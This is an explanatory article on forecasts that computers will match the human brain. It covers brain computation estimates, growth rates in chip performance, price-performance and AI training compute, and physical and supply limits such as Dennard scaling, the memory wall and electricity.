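# Exponential growth in computing power and the prospect of machines built like the human brain

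## What would it mean for a machine to match the brain?

Brains and computers both process information, and for decades forecasters have compared them by speed. Anyone who can put a number on the work a brain does each second can ask when computers will do as much. Some forecasters have gone further and predicted human-level machine intelligence from the answer. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out a well-known version of this argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out another. It has four steps:

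1. **Computing power grows exponentially.** This depends on how fast it is growing now and on what could slow it.
2. **A brain does a finite amount of computation.** Hardly anyone disputes this, but the forecast needs an actual figure, and the figure is hard to get.
3. **Hardware will pass that amount.** Given the first two steps this is arithmetic, and the dates that forecasters gave in the 1990s have mostly come due.
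4. **Human-level intelligence will follow.** Work on brain-inspired chips, simulated brains and large AI systems all bears on this step, as does the question of whether intelligence needs a brain-like machine at all.

"Human-level" in step 4 means general intelligence: the ability to do the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people do.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the other three, and people in the field disagreed about it early on. Moravec defended it from his experience with robot vision. A computer doing one million instructions per second could track a white line, one doing a hundred million could follow a road, and programs seemed to improve about as fast as the computers did. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a leading figure in AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking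 that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Bostrom treated software as a separate requirement, and guessed that neuroscience might supply the necessary principles in about fifteen years.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a brain cell that signals electrically. Pumps in its outer membrane maintain a small voltage difference between the inside and the outside, often about 60 thousandths of a volt. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the inside voltage. If it rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the connections to other cells. At most synapses, it releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity, which neuroscientists consider the main mechanism of learning and memory.

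The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons, roughly 100 trillion synapses and a power consumption of about 20 watts, though some are more reliable than others.

The neuron count comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample can only place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five women's brains, and its data give an average between about 61 and 73 billion. Goriely found no good explanation for the difference. Sex probably doesn't explain it, since there is no evidence that male and female brains of the same weight differ in neuron count.

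The synapse count is even less certain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, traces the figure of 100 trillion to a standard neuroscience textbook, which gives 1,000 synapses per neuron. Other sources Nowinski collects give as many as 30,000 per neuron. One puts 150 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which is more than the textbook's figure for the whole brain. This uncertainty matters more for forecasting than the dispute over neurons, because most methods of estimating the brain's computation count events at synapses. A tenfold error in the number of synapses therefore produces a tenfold error in the result.

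The brain's power consumption of 20 watts is the most certain of the three figures, and the one engineers would like to match. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest supercomputer's consumption at more than a million times as much.

### How computers count, and how they differ from brains

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a machine does per second on numbers with a decimal point. A home computer manages roughly 5 trillion FLOP/s, by the estimate in Live Science's *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest*. LineShine, in Shenzhen, ranked first in TOP500 (2026), the standard ranking of supercomputers, with a measured speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 440,000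 times that of a home computer. It kept first place in the following edition.

A brain doesn't do decimal arithmetic, so a figure in FLOP/s for a brain describes how fast a computer would have to run to do the same job. Published estimates range from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s because what counts as the same job is debatable, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that uses the brain as a unit for measuring a civilisation's computing.

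The two also work differently, in at least three respects.

An ordinary computer keeps its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another. Engineers call this the von Neumann design, and every calculation requires moving data between memory and processor. Adding two numbers can take about 20 femtojoules of energy, while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. In a brain, the synapse that stores a connection's strength also applies it to the passing signal.

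A computer also uses a clock to keep its operations in the right order. The clock in LineShine's processors ticks 1.55 billion times a second. Neurons have no shared clock, and each fires in response to its own inputs. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) points out that how natural systems compute reliably without one is still not well understood.

The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI are fast because they multiply whole grids of numbers at once, including the zeros. Chiel and colleagues contrast this with the brain, where most neurons in the regions that handle memory and decisions are silent most of the time, and each connects to only a tiny fraction of the others.

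The last difference makes FLOP/s an unreliable measure even for computers. LineShine's headline score comes from a benchmark of dense arithmetic, where each of its 13.8 million cores averages about a hundred operations per clock cycle. TOP500 also ranks machines on a sparse problem, where processors spend much of their time waiting for data. LineShine leads that ranking too, at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or one percent of its headline speed. Its dense score is more than twenty times the highest of the usual estimates for the brain, while its sparse score falls in the middle of their range. Nobody has settled which comparison is fairer, though a brain's workload looks more like the sparse problem.

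A general-purpose computer can still imitate a neuron, as it can any process that someone can describe precisely enough, given time and memory. But the mismatch makes the imitation less efficient. Moravec reckoned that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task.

### Three goals that people confuse

"Matching the brain" can mean doing as much computation as a brain does, working in the same style, or reproducing an actual brain in detail. People switch between these meanings, often within a single forecast, but a machine can achieve one without being close to the others.

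LineShine is an example of a machine that matches the brain in amount of computation. Going by its headline score, it does more arithmetic per second than the usual estimates for a brain. Its design is conventional, with clocked processors and separate memory, and it contains no model of a brain unless someone loads one.

Intel's Loihi 2 is an example of matching the brain in style. It is a neuromorphic chip, one that borrows organising principles from the brain. Its artificial neurons signal by spikes and do work only when spikes arrive. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists a Loihi 2 system with 1.15 billion neurons, a little over one percent of the human number. It also cautions that ranking such systems against animal brains by neuron count misses much of what is distinctive about them. The system isn't a copy of any brain. *Opportunities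 and Challenges for Neuromorphic Computing Algorithms and Applications* (Schuman, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) explains that the structure of a neuromorphic machine's network is its program, so the programmer chooses the wiring.

The nearest thing to an actual brain in a computer is a model of a fruit fly's. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. It is based on the connectome of an adult fly, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. Each model neuron is very simple. It adds up incoming charge, leaks some of it away, and fires on reaching a threshold. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body in March 2026. Every 15 milliseconds, the software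 turns events in the virtual world, such as a taste of sugar or dust on an antenna, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then updates the brain model, reads a handful of output neurons, and moves the body accordingly. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom, and eats.

Eon Systems' simulated fly needs neither enormous computing power nor special hardware. One GPU can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, according to *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. But the simulation does not reproduce a fly's mind. Separate controllers, trained earlier to imitate walking flies, produce the leg movements, and the brain model only steers them. What the simulated fly sees has almost no effect on what it does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon Systems lists these limits itself and doesn't claim the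 demonstration proves that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Nobody has come close to this for a human. According to *State of Brain Emulation*, the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a large-scale simulator, cites an earlier run with 86 billion model neurons. But without a human connectome, such a run can have as many neurons as a human brain and still not reproduce any particular person's brain.

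### Simulation and emulation

The third goal also requires distinguishing simulation from emulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues take from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. A *simulation* produces the same outputs as a brain by whatever means, while an *emulation* produces them through the same internal causes, down to a stated level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, and to that extent it simulates the writer. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

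In practice this is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the ability of connections to change, the detail within each neuron, the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and the resolution in time. They set a minimum for a model to count as an emulation, and reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. The virtual fly would score well on wiring but poorly on chemical signals and the ability of connections to change, which puts it somewhere between the two terms.

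Step 4 of the argument requires none of this. General intelligence is defined by what a machine can do, and a machine could have it without resembling a brain internally. A working emulation of a person would also have it, so emulation is one possible but demanding route to step 4.

### The arithmetic of exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. If it starts at $N_0$ and its annual growth factor is $g$, then after $t$ years it is

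$$N(t) = N_0 \, g^{t}$$

A growth factor of 1.41 means growth of 41 percent a year. Forecasters more often quote the doubling time $T$, in years. Either number gives the other:

$$g = 2^{1/T} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g} \approx \frac{0.693}{\ln g}$$

| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | Growth over ten years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 times | 6.6 years |
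| 18 months | 1.59 | about 100 times | 5.0 years |
| 12 months | 2 | about 1,000 times | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 4 | about 1 million times | 1.7 years |

In Moravec's history of computing, the amount of computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. That is a factor of about 1.41 a year (the fortieth root of a million), or a doubling every two years. In the previous forty years, speed had risen only a thousandfold over hand calculation, doubling every four years. Because the doubling time shrank, Moravec called the growth faster than exponential.

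Step 3 needs one more formula. If the best machine now does $N_0$ operations per second and a brain's work takes $C$, the wait until they meet is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{C}{N_0}$$

Forecasters could be so unsure about the brain and still offer dates because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the brain estimate. Bostrom remarked that raising the estimate tenfold would delay the crossing by only three to five years, and the table gives the same range for doubling times of 12 and 18 months. Even the hundredfold spread in current estimates amounts to less than seven doublings. The wait is more sensitive to the growth rate. If the doubling time turns out twice as long, the whole wait doubles, whereas doubling the estimate of the brain's computation adds only one doubling time.

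## How fast is computing power growing?

Strictly, Moore's law describes how many transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, manufacturers can put on one chip, but people use the term for almost any growth in computing. The speed of a chip, the speed a dollar buys and the computation used for the largest AI models are different quantities, and some grow far faster than others. A forecaster who uses the wrong one can be off by decades about when brain-scale hardware will arrive.

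The table below gives recent rates. The transistor row compares two Nvidia chips. The per-chip rate comes from *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute. Most of the other rates come from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which it updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading AI chip | 1.3 | 2.5 years | 2016–2022 |
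| Performance of one AI chip | 1.6 | 1.5 years | since 2015 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| AI computing capacity sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Cost of training the largest models | 3.5 | 7 months | recent years |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 | 5 months | since 2020 |

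### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore's original claim was about the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips come out defective that each working component costs more. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the lowest-cost number at 50, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975.

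*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) breaks down the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling over the same period comes to about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation. This was the largest of the three contributions, but Moore thought cleverness could provide another factor of four at most, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

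People today usually have a doubling time of two years in mind. The number of transistors on Nvidia's AI chips has grown a little more slowly, doubling every two and a half years from 15.3 billion on the P100 in 2016 to 80 billion on the H100 in 2022.

More transistors also produce more heat, and a chip that gets too hot will fail. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink transistors without this problem. Their recipe divides every length in the transistor by a factor $\kappa$, divides the voltage $V$ by the same factor, and adjusts the chemical make-up of the silicon to suit. The current $I$ then falls by $\kappa$, and so does the capacitance $C$, which determines how much charge the circuit must move to switch. It follows that

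$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{VC}{I} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{\kappa} \qquad\quad \text{power} \propto VI \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{\kappa^2} \qquad\quad \text{area} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{\kappa^2}$$

A transistor's power and area shrink by the same factor, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. If $\kappa = 1.4$, an engineer can fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run each one 1.4 times as fast, for 2.8 times as much switching per second, without using more power. Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules by building transistors with $\kappa = 5$, and the electrical behaviour closely matched the prediction. But they found that the voltage change needed to switch a transistor off fully did not shrink, which makes leakage a problem at low voltages.

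The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have continued for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have overheated. Dennard scaling also helps explain why people came to use "Moore's law" for speed, since smaller transistors were also faster until the scaling ended in the mid-2000s.

Chips have kept getting faster since then, but transistor counts explain only part of the gain. The H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI, so it was about a hundred times as fast. It had only five times as many transistors. Better chip designs and shorter number formats account for much of the difference.

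### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the closest modern equivalent of what Moravec tracked, the amount of computation available at a given cost. Epoch AI estimates it for AI chips by adding up the peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so popular chips count for more. The data cover 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The best-fitting growth rate is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. This corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3.

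Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and its close relatives. It then began roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 49 percent figure is an average over both periods, so different start and end dates could change it considerably.

Estimates that cover longer periods show slower growth. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or 32 percent a year. In a separate analysis of how long training runs should last, Epoch AI used a growth rate of 35 percent a year, with an interval of 25 to 47 percent. That interval overlaps with the newer one, so progress may not have sped up.

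Profit margins also affect the figures. By Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip provided about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google doesn't pay itself a profit on its own chips, so their price in the data is close to what they cost to procure, while Nvidia's price includes a large margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, measured price-performance would rise sharply without any improvement in technology.

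### Shorter numbers

The same analysis compares two of Nvidia's flagship chips. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. Over the nine years to 2025, when GB300 sales began, that is also growth of about 49 percent a year.

Some of the improvement in AI chips comes from doing less precise arithmetic. A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, the 0s and 1s of digital data. Scientific computing typically uses 64 bits per number. Shorter formats are less precise but need less storage and less work to process. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles a chip's throughput. AI developers have learned to make their models work with rough numbers, so the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

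The 200-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 already excludes the effect of using shorter numbers. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Counting only operations per second, with 16-bit numbers on the P100 and 4-bit numbers on the GB300, would give a gain of about 800-fold.

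A developer whose model works just as well at 4 bits benefits from the extra factor of four, but engineers can't keep repeating that gain, because there is little or no room to make numbers shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which is worth about a factor of eight. Spread over a decade, that adds 23 percent a year to the growth in plain operations. Anyone who extrapolates a count of plain operations from the past decade is assuming that numbers will keep getting shorter.

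Differences in number format also make machines hard to compare. LineShine's headline score is a measured speed on 64-bit numbers, while an H100's specification sheet lists a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* rates every chip at 32 bits. That keeps the series consistent but understates what the chips can do in modern AI training, which mostly uses shorter formats.

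### How much capacity the world is adding

Total capacity grows faster than price-performance because buyers are also spending more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speeds at 8 bits. One Google TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so the totals rely on earnings reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. In most of the 90 percent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

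On this measure, the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual suppliers can still grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

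Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings in computing capacity sold per quarter in the dataset behind the price-performance estimate. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. That is a sixteenfold rise, or four doublings. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, or about 1.3 doublings. Together, these increases raised the capacity sold per quarter fortyfold, or about 5.3 doublings.

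Peak arithmetic speed is also an imperfect guide to useful work, and it can understate progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

The computing power of the largest single site grows in jumps. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 it was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million, or a peak of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers.

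Epoch AI works out most sites' capacity from their power supply, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that the record capacity is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. This estimate is based on only ten record-holding observations, and when the analysts added realistic random errors to the data, it ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. They don't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would put the record back on trend.

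### Training compute is mostly a story about money

The fastest-growing quantity in the table is the computation used to train the largest language models. Epoch AI finds that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020 among the five largest models at any time, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 for the annual factor and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has also measured growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010 across AI models more broadly.

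Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the usual estimates for a brain are speeds, measured in FLOP/s. A company can raise its training compute by running the same chips for longer, without getting a faster machine. We therefore can't directly infer from the fivefold growth when hardware will match a brain's speed.

It also says rather little about progress in hardware. The cost of training the largest models has been rising 3.5 times a year. Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in cost gives the improvement in what each dollar buys:

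$$\frac{5}{3.5} \approx 1.4$$

A dollar of training therefore buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, in line with the 1.3 to 1.5 from the chip data. The rest of the increase comes from higher spending, which accounts for 78 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add instead of multiplying ($\ln 3.5 / \ln 5$). The result is sensitive to the inputs. If training compute had grown fourfold a year at the same cost growth, computation per dollar would have grown by a factor of only 1.14 a year, and if it had grown sixfold, by 1.7.

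Epoch AI has also broken the growth since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the chips in large training runs became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These multiply to a little less than the measured growth of about 4.2 times a year, because not every model has data on all three. Faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth. That agrees well with the calculation from cost, though both use Epoch AI's databases and so aren't fully independent. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in 2027, after which they would no longer add to the growth.

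How long would it take for computing to grow another 10,000-fold? With an annual growth factor $g$, the time in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln g} = \frac{9.21}{\ln g}$$

At 49 percent a year, $\ln g$ is about 0.40 and the answer is 23 years. The 90 percent interval on that rate gives a range of 18 to 30 years. At fivefold a year, $\ln g$ is 1.61 and the answer is 5.7 years.

The second figure, though it looks much more exciting, assumes that someone will pay the rising costs. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year for 5.7 years, they become about 1,300 times higher, while the computing power each dollar buys grows less than eightfold. A training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost $1.3 billion at the end. Another 5.7 years at the same pace would raise the cost to $1.7 trillion.

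### One exponential or several?

Recent rates cover only a few years, but the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, going back to mechanical calculators. He compared them with a person calculating by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual computing, depending on the measure.

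Nearly all of this growth came after 1940. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold over the century before the Second World War, or about 2 percent a year. From 1940 to 2001, growth averaged 55 percent a year. The revised version (Nordhaus, 2002) gives 30 to 35 percent a year for the twentieth century as a whole, which is far above the rate before the war and well below the rate after 1940.

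Moravec's estimate of prewar progress was much higher than Nordhaus's and suggests a gradual acceleration. Nordhaus's data look more like one sharp break followed by rapid growth. If the growth rate had been climbing steadily, it should have kept climbing after 1940.

The pace of improvement rose for a time. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, which compares several long-run series, includes an estimate from Nordhaus's data of a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or 78 percent a year. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s, even after allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing.

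| Period | Growth in performance or price-performance per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 41% | Moravec |
| 1940–2001 | 55% | Nordhaus |
| 1980s and 1990s | about 78% | AI Impacts, from Nordhaus's data |
| Early 2010s onwards, AI chips | about 32% | Epoch AI |
| 2023–2025, AI chips | 49% | Epoch AI |

These series measure different machines in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the recent 49 percent is slightly below the postwar average that Nordhaus found. The AI boom has greatly increased how much computing the world buys, but it hasn't made price-performance improve faster than usual.

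Postwar growth in computing power came from a succession of technologies, although overall it resembles a single exponential. Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven technologies, with relays giving way to vacuum tubes in the 1940s, tubes to transistors from the mid-1950s, and separate transistors to microprocessors from 1971. Specialised AI chips are the latest addition. Moore found much the same pattern within a single technology, where larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts each improved at their own rate and one of these sources of growth was about to run out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalised this succession into a "law of accelerating returns", but growth rates since 1940 are better evidence for the succession than for acceleration.

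The growth rate that matters for step 1 of the argument depends on which computer is supposed to match the brain. For a machine that an ordinary laboratory or household can afford, the relevant rate is growth in price-performance, roughly 30 to 50 percent a year. If it can be the largest machine anyone is willing to build, computing power has recently grown severalfold a year, and forecasting that growth requires predicting investment as well as engineering.

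## What could slow the growth?

Computing power has grown because chips have improved and because buyers have spent more on them. Physics limits how much arithmetic a chip can do with a given amount of energy, and how fast it can fetch data. Electricity, factories, construction time and money limit how many chips anyone can run.

### Why voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling requires engineers to lower the voltage each time they shrink transistors. In the mid-2000s they largely had to stop because of leakage, the current that still flows when a transistor is off. At room temperature, cutting this current tenfold takes a change of at least 60 millivolts on the control terminal, so cutting it ten-thousandfold takes at least 240 millivolts, however small the transistor. A lower supply voltage leaves less room for that change. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho,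 Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power, when chip features were a micrometre wide, to about 10 percent at 100 nanometres.

With the voltage stuck, smaller transistors make a chip hotter. The energy of each switch is proportional to $CV^2$, the capacitance times the square of the voltage. If engineers shrink every length by $\kappa$, speed up the switching by $\kappa$ and leave $V$ alone, then

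$$\text{heat per area} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\kappa^2}_{\text{transistors}} \times \underbrace{\kappa}_{\text{switching rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{\kappa}}_{\text{capacitance}} = \kappa^2$$

At $\kappa = 1.4$, each generation of chips would give off twice as much heat per square millimetre as the last. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds roughly steady (even an H100 runs at only 1.83 billion cycles a second) and using the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel.

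In the 2010s a new transistor shape, the FinFET, reduced leakage by orders of magnitude, but chips still run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts. At that level, a switched-on transistor would carry only about four times as much current as a switched-off one, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. One estimate that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve the energy per switch. According to another, some circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, which would cut the energy per switch twelvefold.

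### How efficient can silicon get?

Ho and colleagues also estimated how far efficiency can improve in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. They counted two main uses of energy, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them, and gave each a wide range. A 4-bit operation, for example, might switch from 30 to 3,000 transistors. By sampling randomly from these ranges, they reached a central estimate of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for number length, that is about 200 times better than an H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the improvement could easily be as little as 40-fold or as much as 1,000-fold.

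The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement on the H100, which came out in 2022, would take until the early 2040s. The estimated range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold gives dates from the mid-2030s to about 2050. The estimated limits don't cover designs that combine memory and processing.

A more fundamental limit applies to any machine that discards information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least

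$$E = kT \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes at least $10^{-16}$ joules, or about 35,000 times as much. Ordinary silicon can't close that gap, because random heat would flip bits that engineers stored with so little energy. Reliable storage probably takes ten to a hundred times more, and the wires add their own cost. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the Landauer limit, but it would require a substantially different kind of chip.

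Energy is still a small part of the cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper, unless efficiency improved or electricity got cheaper. Price-performance can therefore grow faster than energy efficiency for some years, but not indefinitely.

### The memory wall

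A chip can only do arithmetic on data that has reached it, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the peak speed of server chips tripled every two years for two decades, while the bandwidth of main memory (how much data it can deliver per second) grew 1.6-fold every two years and that of the links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the 20 years, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and links 30 times.

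Memory speed limits how fast large language models can write. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Each weight needs about two operations per token. An H100 could do that arithmetic in about 16 microseconds, but its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reading the weights takes nearly 5 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time.

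Gholami and colleagues measured the effect by running two older language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on the same processor. The models are about the same size and need about the same amount of arithmetic. But GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes all its text at once.

Companies can reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. This works less well for long conversations. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that a model also keeps intermediate results for each conversation, and the chip has to reread them for every new token. With GPT-3's design, a conversation of 128,000 tokens would need 618 gigabytes for these results, compared with 350 for the weights. Newer designs need far less, with the 70-billion-weight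 version of Llama 3 needing 43 gigabytes for a conversation of the same length.

Buyers can also get more bandwidth by buying more chips. The total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has been growing 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The memory wall has therefore made computing more expensive without stopping the build-out. It is a bigger problem for forecasts based on the speed of a single chip. Gholami and colleagues found growth equivalent to 73 percent a year for arithmetic but only 26 percent for memory bandwidth, which doubles every three years at that rate. If a brain's workload is closer to a sparse problem than a dense one, the slower rate is the better guide. Neuromorphic chips are designed to avoid the memory wall by placing memory beside the computation.

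### Electricity, chip production and construction

The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that their power needs had been growing 2.1-fold a year. On that trend, they would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which only the largest power plants can produce.

The world generates enough electricity for this. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly double their 2025 consumption but less than 4 percent of expected world demand. Supplying so much power in one place, or even one country, is harder. Thirty gigawatts would take up about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Developers can ease the problem by spreading a training run over several sites, as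 Google did for its Gemini Ultra model.

Chip production has been the tighter limit recently. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was short until early 2025, when the manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then ran short, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. All three major memory suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

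The supply of processors may be the next limit. AI companies have expanded by outbidding makers of phones and PCs for factory capacity, but they can only do that until they have most of it. Further growth then requires new factories, which take four to five years to build.

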